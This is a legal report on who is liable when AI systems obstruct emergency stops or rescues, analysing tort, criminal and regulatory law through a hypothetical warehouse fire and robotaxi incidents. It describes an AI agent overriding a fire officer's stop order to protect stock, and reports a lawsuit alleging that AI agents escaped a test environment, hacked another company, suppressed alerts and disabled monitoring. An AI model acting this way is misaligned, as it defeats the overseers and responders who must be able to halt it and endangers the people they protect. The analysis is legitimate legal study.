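# Liability for AI systems that interfere with human oversight in emergencies

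## The problem and the legal terms it needs

The law of liability for AI interference in emergencies determines who must pay compensation, face punishment or change their practices after an AI system has kept people from stopping it or from reaching someone in danger. No statute or line of cases goes by that name, so lawyers have to assemble it from the law of accidents, dangerous products, crime and workplace safety, most of which predates AI systems. Liability has become a practical question because companies now give AI agents (software that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools and machines) control of equipment that can hurt people.

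In this report, an intervention is a human attempt to stop, correct or override an AI system, or to help people in danger where the system operates. Interference is conduct by an AI system that prevents, delays or undoes an intervention. An emergency is a situation in which serious harm is imminent and delay makes the harm worse.

### The warehouse example

In an invented case, a logistics company stores solvents and other chemicals in a warehouse where an AI agent runs the doors, cooling and ventilation. One night a fire breaks out and a worker cannot get to an exit. The fire officer in charge orders the ventilation off because the fans are feeding air to the fire and pushing smoke towards the worker. The fans stop, then start again. Smoke drives the rescue crew back, delaying them by nine minutes, and the worker is dead when they arrive.

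What went on inside the control system could be any of the following:

1. The order never reached the agent. The officer hit a switch on the wall, which cut the fans, but a broken network link kept the signal from the agent, whose ordinary routine restarts any fan that has stopped.
2. The order reached the agent, which rejected it. The logistics company had set it up to obey only staff on a list, and the fire officer was not on the list.
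3. The agent's log contains an entry that identifies the order as a genuine one from the fire service, and a later entry that gives protecting the stock as the reason for restarting the fans.
4. The log reads as in version 3. In addition, the company that built the agent had seen the same behaviour in its own tests, in 12 of 400 fire drills.

The nine minutes and the death are the same in all four versions. Version 1 is a failure to stop unless further evidence shows that the agent registered the order. Version 2 is interference that people designed in for an understandable reason, since an agent that obeyed anyone claiming to be a fire officer would let a saboteur switch off the ventilation in a building full of solvents. In version 3, much depends on whether a log entry can be evidence that software knew something or is only text that the software produced. In version 4, the inquiry returns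 to people, because someone at the company had read the drill results or should have.

In this fire, the fans needed to be off. In another, with toxic fumes building up and no flames near the vents, the officer might have wanted them at full power. A stop should therefore put a system in what is called a safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but doesn't specify what counts as one or who may call for it.

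### Who could answer for the death

The developer is the company that builds or trains the system. Often there are two developers, one that trained a general-purpose model and one that turned it into a product for warehouses. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the system, here the logistics company, which also wrote the list in version 2. The overseer is the person assigned to watch the agent and stop it if needed, perhaps a night-shift employee with a dozen screens. The parties also include individual executives, such as the one who read about the 12 drills and approved the sale anyway.

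The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on 7 July 2026 on how English law would assign liability among these parties for harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not law, though English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model would probably owe no duty of care for uses it could not foresee. The maker of the warehouse product and the logistics company are therefore more likely to face claims.

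Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce also concedes that, at high levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to hold providers liable unless tort law (the law of civil wrongs) develops further. These can both be true, because an agent that acts alone leaves no user to blame but also makes it harder to identify a careless decision by the people who built it.

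A contract between developer and deployer can shift the cost of an injury from one to the other. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The worker's family signed no such contract, but in most US states it cannot sue the employer for negligence, in exchange for workers' compensation that it receives without having to prove fault. Any lawsuit then has to be against someone else, usually the developer. Many states make an exception if the employer intended the injury, and some also make one if the employer knew that injury was practically certain.

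Nobody can sue or charge the agent, because only something with legal personality can be a party to a case. Burges Salmon's *Should AI be given legal personality?* describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, such as owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued in one's own name. Companies, a river in New Zealand and temples in India have this status, but AI systems at present do not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, described granting it to them as a "perhaps radical" option. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission also observed that somebody would have to invent a way of punishing an AI system for a crime. The warehouse agent has no money to pay damages and no liberty to lose. At a panel in Washington in October 2026, the former Federal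 Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke told technology companies that lawyers were coming for them, not their models (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

If a human night watchman had carelessly restarted the fans, the logistics company would be liable as his employer, however well it had trained him. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that it requires a wrongdoer who is a person, so it does not cover the acts of an AI tool. If an AI agent restarted the fans instead, the family would have to show that the company's own people were at fault or rely on a rule that requires no fault.

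English law offers a partial substitute, because some duties remain with the party that owes them, whoever does the work. In the Taskforce's example, as A&O Shearman describe it, a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought, even if the trust itself had taken every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is of the same kind, so it would help the family's claim against the logistics company if the worker was its employee.

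### Civil, criminal and regulatory liability

The fire could lead to three sorts of proceedings at once, with different purposes and different demands on the evidence.

Civil liability is about compensation. The family sues and must prove that its account is more likely true than not, a standard English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Germany and some other countries set a higher standard, under which the judge must in principle be convinced. To prove negligence in England, the family must show that the defendant owed the worker a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the required standard, that this caused the death, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable.

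Criminal liability exists to punish and deter. The state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For serious offences, it must usually also prove that the defendant had a particular state of mind. A convicted executive may go to prison, and a convicted company pays a fine. According to Keith, speakers at the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

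Regulatory liability is meant to prevent future accidents. A public authority enforces safety rules through orders, recalls and penalties, and can do so before anyone is hurt. The standard of proof depends on the procedure. US agencies that impose civil penalties generally have to meet the same standard as a private claimant. In Britain a breach of workplace safety law is itself a crime, so the criminal standard applies. But once the prosecution has proved that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable to avoid it.

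The standards matter because much about the fire will remain uncertain. If the experts conclude that there was a 70 per cent chance that a prompt rescue would have saved the worker, the family will have proved causation, but a manslaughter prosecution would fail.

In each kind of proceeding the law may also ask about the defendant's fault, and the possible answers form a ladder.

- Strict liability, the lowest rung, does not depend on any fault: the maker of a defective product can be liable however careful it was.
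- Negligence is being unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have seen and guarded against.
- Recklessness is being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway.
- Knowledge is being aware that a fact is so, or that a result is practically certain.

In version 1 the natural complaint is negligence, because a safety-critical order depended on one network link. In version 4 the developer knew that the agent had overridden fire officers in 3 per cent of the drills, but not that a worker would die in this fire. A prosecutor would therefore try recklessness. The argument would be about whether 3 per cent is a substantial risk when the harm is death, and what reason the developer had for selling the agent before fixing it. A company has no mind of its own, so courts must first decide whose awareness counts as the company's, a step known as attribution. Several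 bills pending in late 2026 would rewrite parts of the ladder for AI agents.

### Why emergencies are a special case

Most legal means of stopping something dangerous are slow. A neighbour who objects to a leaking tank can ask a court for an injunction, but courts do not grant injunctions within minutes. Damages are awarded after the harm and cannot undo a death. Liability can therefore protect people in an emergency only if the prospect of paying damages leads developers and deployers to build and test their systems more carefully beforehand.

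People may fail to stop a machine in time even when anyone is allowed to stop it. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station on 27 February 2026 and lay there as his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the button. He died ten days later. The hazard was visible, anyone could press the button without permission, and the escalator had no software that could restart it. Letting anyone stop an escalator also creates a risk, because a halt without warning can injure riders.

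In the warehouse, the fire officer's authority to stop the system is itself in dispute, because responders (firefighters, paramedics, police officers and others who come to an emergency) are people the system has not encountered before. A stop instruction is a command to halt or hand over control, given by a person entitled to give it. Perez finds that US law has not assigned that entitlement for AI systems, because Congress has enacted no regime for stopping them and the state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose without giving anyone the power to order a halt. The fire officer would have to rely on the fire service's general powers, which legislators wrote with human owners and occupiers in mind.

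Something close to version 2 has already happened on a public road. During a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a driverless Waymo taxi blocked emergency crews for over three minutes while a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). A human was checking credentials in that case, but the responder faced the same difficulty. On 8 July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a disturbing trend" of the cars getting in the way of police, ambulances and fire trucks, as Axios reported in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Not every obstruction injures someone. After a robotaxi blocked an ambulance at a shooting in Austin, the head of the local ambulance service told CBS News,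 in *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, that his crews had been on scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe patients had been harmed as a result.

### What the courts have decided so far

By mid-November 2026, no reported judgment had come to light on who is liable when an AI system interferes with a rescue or an emergency stop. There is still little litigation over AI harm in general. Few cases had reached the English courts when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its statement, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

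The closest US case is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is interference with oversight, but not during an emergency such as a fire or rescue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, and wants court orders, the surrender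 of profits and $2,500 for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

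## Preventing a rescue: the older law and the case of driverless cars

Judges have not yet ruled on software that holds up a rescue, but they have often ruled on people who do. They start from the rule that, under the common law (the judge-made law of England and most US states), a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, however easy the rescue would be. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), the California Court of Appeal borrowed a phrase from the Restatement (Second) of Torts to describe what the bystander may do: "sit on the dock, smoke his cigar, and watch the other drown". The Restatement is a summary of US law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. It isn't legislation, but courts often adopt its sections.

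But the man on the dock may not hold back someone else who is about to dive in. The textbook writer William Prosser, whom the same judges quoted, thought that a person with no duty to help must still take reasonable care not to prevent others from helping.

### The duty not to prevent a rescue

Under section 326 of the Restatement, a defendant who intentionally stops a third person from giving someone aid necessary to prevent physical harm is liable for physical harm caused by the lack of that aid.

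Section 327 makes a defendant liable for negligently preventing or disabling a third person from giving necessary aid, with the added condition that he knows or has reason to know that the person is giving the aid or is ready to give it. A defendant has "reason to know" a fact if he has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. He has no duty to investigate.

*Riggs v. Colis*, decided by the Idaho Court of Appeals in 1985, shows how much the difference between the two sections can matter. Wayne Martinelli was slashing David Riggs with a knife in a tavern when Riggs's friend Danny Knapp moved to help. Another man, John Colis, pointed a second knife at Knapp and told him not to move. Colis said he had drawn it in self-defence, and the trial judge believed him and threw out Riggs's claim. The appeal judges sent the case back because a jury could infer from the same facts that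 Colis meant to keep Knapp away. They also held that a claim under either section requires a victim, a rescuer and someone who gets in the rescuer's way, and that the defendant must actually have prevented the aid. The restarted fans in the warehouse example raise the same question about purpose, but there is no person in Colis's position to cross-examine about it.

*Soldano* is the better-known case, and it went further. According to the complaint, on 9 August 1977 a customer of Happy Jack's Saloon crossed the street to the Circle Inn and told an employee, later identified as the bartender, that someone had threatened a man at the saloon. He asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the telephone. The bartender refused both. Rudolph Villanueva shot and killed Darrell Soldano at the saloon, and Soldano's young son sued the owner of the Circle Inn.

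The owner argued that lending a telephone is a form of help, and that nobody has a legal duty to help. The trial judge dismissed the claim. The appeal judges agreed that the bartender had no duty to go to anyone's aid, but held that he had a duty to let the customer call or to make the call himself. They weighed factors from an earlier California case, including how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the conduct was and how much of a burden the duty would have placed on the defendant. The bartender had heard about the threat, and a local call would have cost him nothing.

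The judges limited the duty to the public part of a business during opening hours, and to cases where the person asking has clearly conveyed that someone is in imminent danger of physical harm. A householder may turn a stranger away, because the stranger may be lying. The judges also admitted that the facts fell slightly outside section 327 and described their decision as a logical extension of it. They allowed the case to go to trial without finding the owner liable, and as an intermediate court they could not settle the law even for California.

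A lawyer would still cite *Soldano* in a case about an AI agent, partly because the judges were willing to stretch section 327 to cover a new kind of obstruction. The judges also relied on a note in the Restatement under which a person can prevent aid by destroying the usefulness of something the rescuer is using. That seems to cover a switch that the fire officer has pressed but software has overridden.

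*Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, a 2011 law review article, notes that the Restatement (Third) replaces the division of the Restatement (Second) that contains sections 326 and 327. But a later Restatement does not overrule court decisions that adopted the older sections.

### The warehouse fire under sections 326 and 327

The companies in the warehouse example could not rely on the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger, because their equipment pushed smoke towards the worker, which is an action rather than a failure to act. The worker's family could therefore plead ordinary negligence without either section. With the sections, they could also directly answer the defence that the fire, not the company, killed him, because delaying the rescuer is enough for liability if timely help would have saved him.

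It is hard to decide who prevented the rescue. The worker is the victim and the fire officer is the rescuer, but the third party has to be someone a court can hold liable. The family must therefore treat a company or an employee, rather than the agent, as the third party and ask what that company or employee did and knew.

- In version 1, where a broken link kept the order from the agent, nobody meant to keep the fire crew out, so section 326 fails. Section 327 might reach the overseer if an alarm told her that firefighters were inside and she watched the fans restart. The engineer who relied on a single link knew of no rescue, because none was under way when he designed the system. A court could reply that a fire service is always "ready to give" aid, but ordinary negligence would be a simpler claim.
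- In version 2, a manager deliberately wrote a list that shut out everyone except staff. He intended to stop intruders, though, and he was not practically certain that the list would ever obstruct a firefighter. Negligence is easier to argue than in version 1, since anyone who stores solvents should expect the fire service one day. The company would answer with the reasoning in *Soldano* about strangers who may be lying. That answer is weaker for a warehouse than for a home, because the company could have given the fire service credentials in advance.
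- In version 3, section 326 would fit almost exactly if an employee had written the log entries. He would have recognised a rescue and obstructed it to protect the stock. The owner of the Circle Inn could be liable for what his bartender knew and did because the bartender was an employee. The agent is not one, so any intention that a court found in the log would have no owner, unless the law attributed it to a company.
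- In version 4, the developer's staff had the drill results, but a 3 per cent rate is well short of practical certainty, so section 326 still fails. The results would, however, be strong evidence of negligence, because they show that the developer did not merely have the means to foresee this kind of obstruction but had already watched it happen.

### Crimes of obstruction

The Texas *Penal Code* has an offence that seems to fit a modern *Soldano*. Section 42.062 applies to anyone who knowingly prevents or interferes with another individual's emergency call or other request for help, or who recklessly makes a telephone or similar device unusable. Both offences are misdemeanours for a first offender and felonies for someone with a previous conviction under the section. In *Crenshanda Williams v. State* (2019), decided by the Court of Appeals for the First District of Texas, the defendant had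 been sentenced to a year in jail for the knowing offence, which the trial court replaced with 18 months' probation.

Only an "individual" can commit either offence. Justia's *2022 Texas Statutes* defines an individual as a living human being, including an unborn child. Other sections of the code apply to a "person", which in Texas includes corporations. The word "individual" therefore appears to exclude companies, though not the people who work for them, and certainly excludes software. The code also defines an "act" as a bodily movement. No human body moves when an AI agent drops a call, so a prosecutor would have to look for an earlier human act or an omission by someone with a legal duty to step in.

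Section 42.062 also defines emergencies narrowly. Someone must be in fear of an imminent assault or property must be in imminent danger, or the caller must reasonably believe so. A heart attack does not qualify, and a warehouse fire qualifies only because it endangers the building, not because it endangers the worker. None of the four versions involves a blocked request for help, since the fire crew had already arrived. Even if the agent in version 3 had also cut off the trapped worker's call, the prosecution would still fail, because only the software could be said to have acted knowingly.

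California's general offence, section 148 of its Penal Code, applies to anyone who "willfully resists, delays, or obstructs" a public officer, police officer or emergency medical technician. The maximum penalty is a year in county jail and a $1,000 fine. Section 148.2 is closer to the warehouse case because it applies at the scene of a fire or other emergency and covers both interfering with firefighters and disobeying their lawful orders. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* reproduces both sections.

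KEG Lawyers' *Resisting Arrest Laws in California* explains that to act wilfully, a defendant must intend the action but need not intend to break the law or injure anyone. A prosecutor in the warehouse case would still struggle to find a person who did the forbidden act at the relevant time. Nobody intended the restart in version 1. The manager in version 2 intended to write the list, but he wrote it before there was a fire or an order to disobey. In version 3, the conduct and the apparent reason for it both came from the agent. The executive in version 4 took a risk in an office, perhaps recklessly, but being reckless about what software may do is not the same as wilfully disobeying a fire officer.

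If the fire officer had reached the overseer by telephone and she had refused to halt the system, she would be the easiest person to convict, even though she has the least influence over how the agent behaves.

Some California fire rules omit the word "willfully". The state fire code, as the City of Fairfield reproduces it, prohibits obstructing fire department operations or disobeying a lawful command of the officer in charge. Public.Law's *Public Resources Code section 4165* contains a similar offence for forest fires. Under these rules, a prosecutor would not have to prove wilfulness, unless a court implied some mental element. The prosecutor would still need to show that a company obstructs firefighters when its software does.

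That argument is most promising in England. The *Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006* makes it an offence to obstruct or hinder firefighters, ambulance crews and certain other rescuers "without reasonable excuse" while they are responding to an emergency. Emergencies include present or imminent threats of death, serious injury and serious damage to property or the environment. The obstruction need not be physical, and interfering with the rescuers' equipment is enough. A "person" in a British statute normally includes a company. The Act does not use words such as "wilfully" or "knowingly", although English judges usually presume that Parliament meant a crime to require some guilty state of mind.

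If a court accepted that the logistics company was hindering the crew through its ventilation system, the next question would be whether the company had an excuse. An unforeseeable network fault might excuse version 1. A security list might excuse version 2, though less convincingly if the company had never consulted the fire service. In version 3, the company might say it had no warning of what its agent would do. The developer in version 4 did have a warning, but it would say that the logistics company was running the fans.

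The penalty in England is only a fine, though the fine has had no upper limit since 2015. The Act does not cover the police, whom the Police Act 1996 protects separately, as Police Professional's *HOC 3/2007 The Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006* explains. Scotland has a separate offence under the Scottish Parliament's *Emergency Workers (Scotland) Act 2005*, which applies only if the obstructer "knows or ought to" know that he is dealing with an emergency worker. "Ought to" sets a negligence standard, so someone who carelessly fails to recognise an emergency worker can be convicted.

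### Driverless cars in the way

Robotaxis are the AI systems that responders meet most often. Neither the Dallas explosion nor the Austin shooting is proof that one has caused a death, and most such obstructions are failures to stop or to move, not interference. A robotaxi that halts in front of a fire engine may have no good rule for what to do next, and its designers would normally regard halting as the safe state. That is sensible for a car alone on a quiet street, but a car that stands still in front of an ambulance does harm. Responders need to be able to make it move as well as stop it. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the police news site Officer.com, mentions a Nashville police officer who moved a Waymo himself when it was blocking traffic.

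Section 42.03 of the Texas Penal Code fits these cases better than section 42.062. It makes it a crime to obstruct a street intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, "regardless of the means of creating the obstruction". The section applies to any "person", so a company can be a defendant. Knowingly blocking an emergency vehicle that is using its siren or lights is a felony. The offence does not require anyone to be hurt, so the Austin crew's quick arrival would not be a defence.

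The same section covers anyone who disobeys a reasonable order to move given by someone he "knows to be or is informed is" a police officer or firefighter. Under that wording, being told can be enough, without any check of credentials. This is relevant to the Dallas incident, in which a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification. It is unclear whether a few minutes of checking would count as disobedience, or whether the section applies to a dispatcher who is not on the street.

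A prosecution of the company would probably depend on whether it was reckless. A robotaxi operator that has read the federal road safety regulator's letter of July 2026 can hardly deny knowing that its cars sometimes block responders. It could still argue that the risk on any one trip is tiny, or that the benefits of driverless cars justify the risk. The prosecutor would also have to link the company's state of mind to individual people. In Texas, the relevant category is the "high managerial agent", which according to Public.Law's *Tex. Penal Code Section 7.21* includes a company's officers and certain employees with major responsibilities.

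### California's rules for robotaxis and responders

California has tried to avoid arguments about anyone's state of mind. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), signed on 27 September 2024, sets out what driverless car companies must do when emergency responders need them to act. Its rules on responders took effect on 1 July 2026 and apply to vehicles with no human operator on board. The statute places the duties on the "manufacturer", which can be a firm that fits driverless technology to another company's cars.

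A manufacturer must keep a dedicated telephone line open to responders whenever its cars are on public roads, and a human must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link, so that a responder standing beside it can reach a remote operator, again within 30 seconds. The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it. If the car has an override system for someone at the scene, police and firefighters must have access to it and training in its use. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the rules on voice links and overrides, but their manufacturers must still provide the telephone line.

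Responders can also clear an area by sending the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message," which identifies the area and how long cars should keep away from it. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. AB 1777 is a vehicle law, not an AI law, but it names a group of people whose orders the company must act on. Perez found no such provision in state AI statutes, and the fire officer at the warehouse has no equivalent authority.

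The two-minute limit applies to the manufacturer's instruction, not to the cars' departure. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the 28 April press release announcing the state Department of Motor Vehicles' detailed rules, describes a stricter requirement, under which cars already inside the zone "must exit" and no more may enter. But the department rewrote its definition of an avoidance area after commenters objected that a draft went beyond the statute, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The version in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, which covers testing, again describes a duty to issue an instruction. On that wording, a company that sends the instruction on time has met that duty even if no car moves.

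San Francisco may have seen an example within days. Live in the Future, a technology site, reported that about a dozen Waymo cars sat in gridlock there on 4 July until their batteries died and they were towed. The article is weak evidence for its claim that the chain between a responder's order and a car's departure broke down. Its dates conflict, since it also puts the event seventeen days after the law took effect, and cars boxed in by traffic cannot leave even if they receive the instruction promptly.

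For ordinary traffic violations, AB 1777 lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the department within 72 hours. Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine under the statute. The manufacturer can contest it, and it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. An earlier draft would have made manufacturers liable for violations through the traffic courts. The Judicial Council of California, which runs the state's courts, opposed that plan as "not operationally viable" in its letter *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), and the enacted version does not contain it.

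The Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, said the notices would provide data to help the department adjust companies' permits. The penalties apply to these permits. The department may not renew a permit or expand its scope unless the manufacturer certifies that it complies with the duties on telephone lines, voice links and overrides. The California DMV can also suspend a permit or limit a fleet's size, speed or operating area, and it lists suspension and restriction as possible consequences when cars violate an emergency zone. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the department can send manufacturers "Preliminary Information Notices". When the rules came out, Waymo said it was reviewing them, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

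These penalties apply only to the manufacturer, not to the passenger or the remote operator, and the department doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent, reckless or aware of the obstruction. A call that goes unanswered for 31 seconds is a breach whatever the reason, though the department can consider the circumstances when it chooses a sanction. A company can therefore lose permission to operate part of its fleet over an obstruction that prosecutors couldn't prosecute as a crime.

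None of this compensates an injured person, but it could help one in court. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The judges in *Soldano* mentioned the presumption but did not apply it, because the bartender had broken no statute. If someone died because a robotaxi company left a paramedic's call unanswered, the family could cite the 30-second rule, and the company would have to show it had still behaved reasonably.

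## Knowing, reckless and negligent interference

California can suspend a robotaxi company's permit regardless of what anyone at the company knew. Heavier consequences, including prison sentences and punitive damages (money that a court awards to punish the defendant, on top of compensation), usually depend on what the people involved knew. In some US states, whether an injured worker can sue the employer also depends on this. This section considers only individual people as defendants. It leaves aside whether software can know anything and whether a court may add together what several employees knew.

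### The definitions in the Model Penal Code

US lawyers usually start from the definitions in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. The Code has no force until a legislature enacts it. Pennsylvania enacted the definitions almost word for word. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (Scott England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose rules on guilty states of mind show the Code's influence.

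The Code distinguishes between circumstances and results. A circumstance is a fact that already exists, such as the fact that the order to stop the fans came from the fire officer. A result is something the defendant's conduct causes, such as the worker's death.

| State of mind | Circumstance: "this is a stop instruction" | Result: "someone will be hurt" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | The person is aware that the circumstance exists | The person is aware that the conduct is "practically certain" to cause the result |
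| Reckless | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that it exists | The person consciously disregards such a risk that the result will follow |
| Negligent | The person "should be aware" of such a risk but is not | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not |

Recklessness also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, so it is harder to prove in a criminal court than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim. The Code places purpose above all three levels. It applies when a person is trying to cause the harm, and nobody in the warehouse example wanted the worker dead. Proof of a higher level counts as proof of every lower one.

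Suppose the overseer in version 3 sees the officer's order on her screen, recognises it as genuine and lets the fans restart because she believes the building is empty. She knows the circumstance (the order) but not the result (the worker's death), so a prosecutor could charge her with knowingly obstructing a firefighter but not with knowingly killing the worker. If she instead thinks someone might still be inside, she is probably reckless about the death.

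Legislators can also make mistakes with this distinction. Under section 2.02(4), if an offence names one state of mind without distinguishing between the offence's elements, that state of mind applies to all of them unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. A new crime of "knowingly interfering with a stop instruction and causing injury" might therefore require proof that the defendant was practically certain of the injury, which prosecutors could hardly ever provide. The provision has already caused problems in the case law, as England documents. If an offence names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

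### England and continental Europe

English criminal law has no separate level of fault for knowing that a result will follow. Under the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998), the jury in a murder trial may find that the defendant intended death or serious injury if he realised that his actions were virtually certain to cause it.

The leading case on recklessness is *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers outside a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the papers would burn out. The fire spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage, according to E-Law Resources' *R v G & R*. Under an earlier decision, *Caldwell*, a person could be reckless without having given any thought to an obvious risk. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the boys' convictions. The High Court of Australia later summarised the decision as making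 foresight of the consequences essential.

Under the current English test, as given in LexisNexis' *Recklessness definition*, the defendant must be aware of a risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knows about. Unlike the American definition, the English one doesn't require a "substantial" risk. In a 2006 appeal, available from The National Archives, the Court of Appeal rejected a defendant's argument that the prosecution had to prove he foresaw "an obvious and significant risk". Not having to prove a substantial risk would help an English prosecutor in version 4, where defence lawyers would otherwise argue that 3 per cent is too small. The dispute would instead be about whether selling the agent was reasonable.

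A prosecutor who could not prove that the defendant was aware of the risk might still charge gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require awareness. The offence requires an obvious and serious risk of death and a breach of duty so bad that the jury considers it criminal.

In Germany, Italy and many other civil-law countries, a person who sees that harm is possible and accepts it has acted intentionally, even if they are far from certain it will happen. Under this doctrine, called *dolus eventualis*, someone who sees the risk but seriously trusts that the harm will not happen is only negligent. Two executives might read about the 12 failed drills and approve the sale, one writing "we can live with that" in the margin and the other writing that the next update will fix the problem before any real fire. An American jury could find both reckless, while a German court might convict the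 first of an intentional crime and the second of a negligent one.

Italian judges faced a similar choice after a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in 2007. The chief executive of the company's Italian subsidiary had put off spending on fire protection at the plant because it was due to close. The trial court convicted him of intentional homicide on the basis of *dolus eventualis*. The appeal court reduced this to a form of negligent manslaughter, and Italy's highest court agreed in 2014 that he had foreseen the danger without accepting the deaths. The doctrine shifts the argument from how likely the harm seemed to how the defendant felt about it, but this is also difficult to prove, because it is unclear how a court can reliably detect acceptance in someone who hoped that nothing would happen.

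### The engineer, the manager and the executive

The engineer who reads the drill results in version 4 would probably be charged with recklessness, and whether the charge succeeds would depend largely on what he does next. If he reports the failures and his superiors overrule him, it would be hard to argue that he disregarded the risk. If he files the results and signs off on the release, he consciously takes the risk, and a jury would have to decide whether it was substantial and unjustifiable. He could fairly point out that most restarts would injure nobody, so the risk of death is well below 3 per cent. But the jury could also consider the severity of the harm and how little a repair would have cost.

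He would have a better defence if he honestly believed the drills were so artificial that the agent would behave differently in a real fire. He would then have been unaware of the risk, and so at most negligent.

In a variant of this case, an engineer proposes the drills but a manager declines, so nobody runs them. If she has no idea that anything is wrong, she is at most negligent, but if she suspects a fault and declines anyway, she is reckless. She could be treated as *knowing* about the fault only under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

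Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the fryer had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers for the US market. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent, which requires knowledge of the infringement.

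The lower appeal court had thought it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), eight of the nine justices rejected that test as too loose. They ruled against Pentalpha anyway, because a jury could find that it had blinded itself. Wilful blindness has two requirements:

1. The defendant personally believes that the fact is very likely to be true.
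2. The defendant deliberately does something to avoid finding out.

The manager meets the first requirement only if she believed that the agent probably had the fault. An unanswered email from a worried engineer would be useful evidence, but it would not prove that she believed this, because she might have thought he was wrong. The second requirement is harder for the prosecution to prove. Declining to commission a test closely resembles the indifference that the justices found insufficient. Cancelling a scheduled drill, or giving an outside auditor a version of the agent that could not restart the fans, would be closer to what Pentalpha did to its lawyer.

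The prosecutor's job may be easier in a state that follows the Code, because section 2.02(7) does not require proof of deliberate avoidance. A person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. But both this rule and the *Global-Tech* test concern only facts that already exist. New Jersey's statute makes this limit explicit. Awareness of a high probability is enough for a circumstance, while a result still requires practical certainty (Justia, *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2022). The manager could therefore count as knowing about the fault without counting as knowing that it would kill someone.

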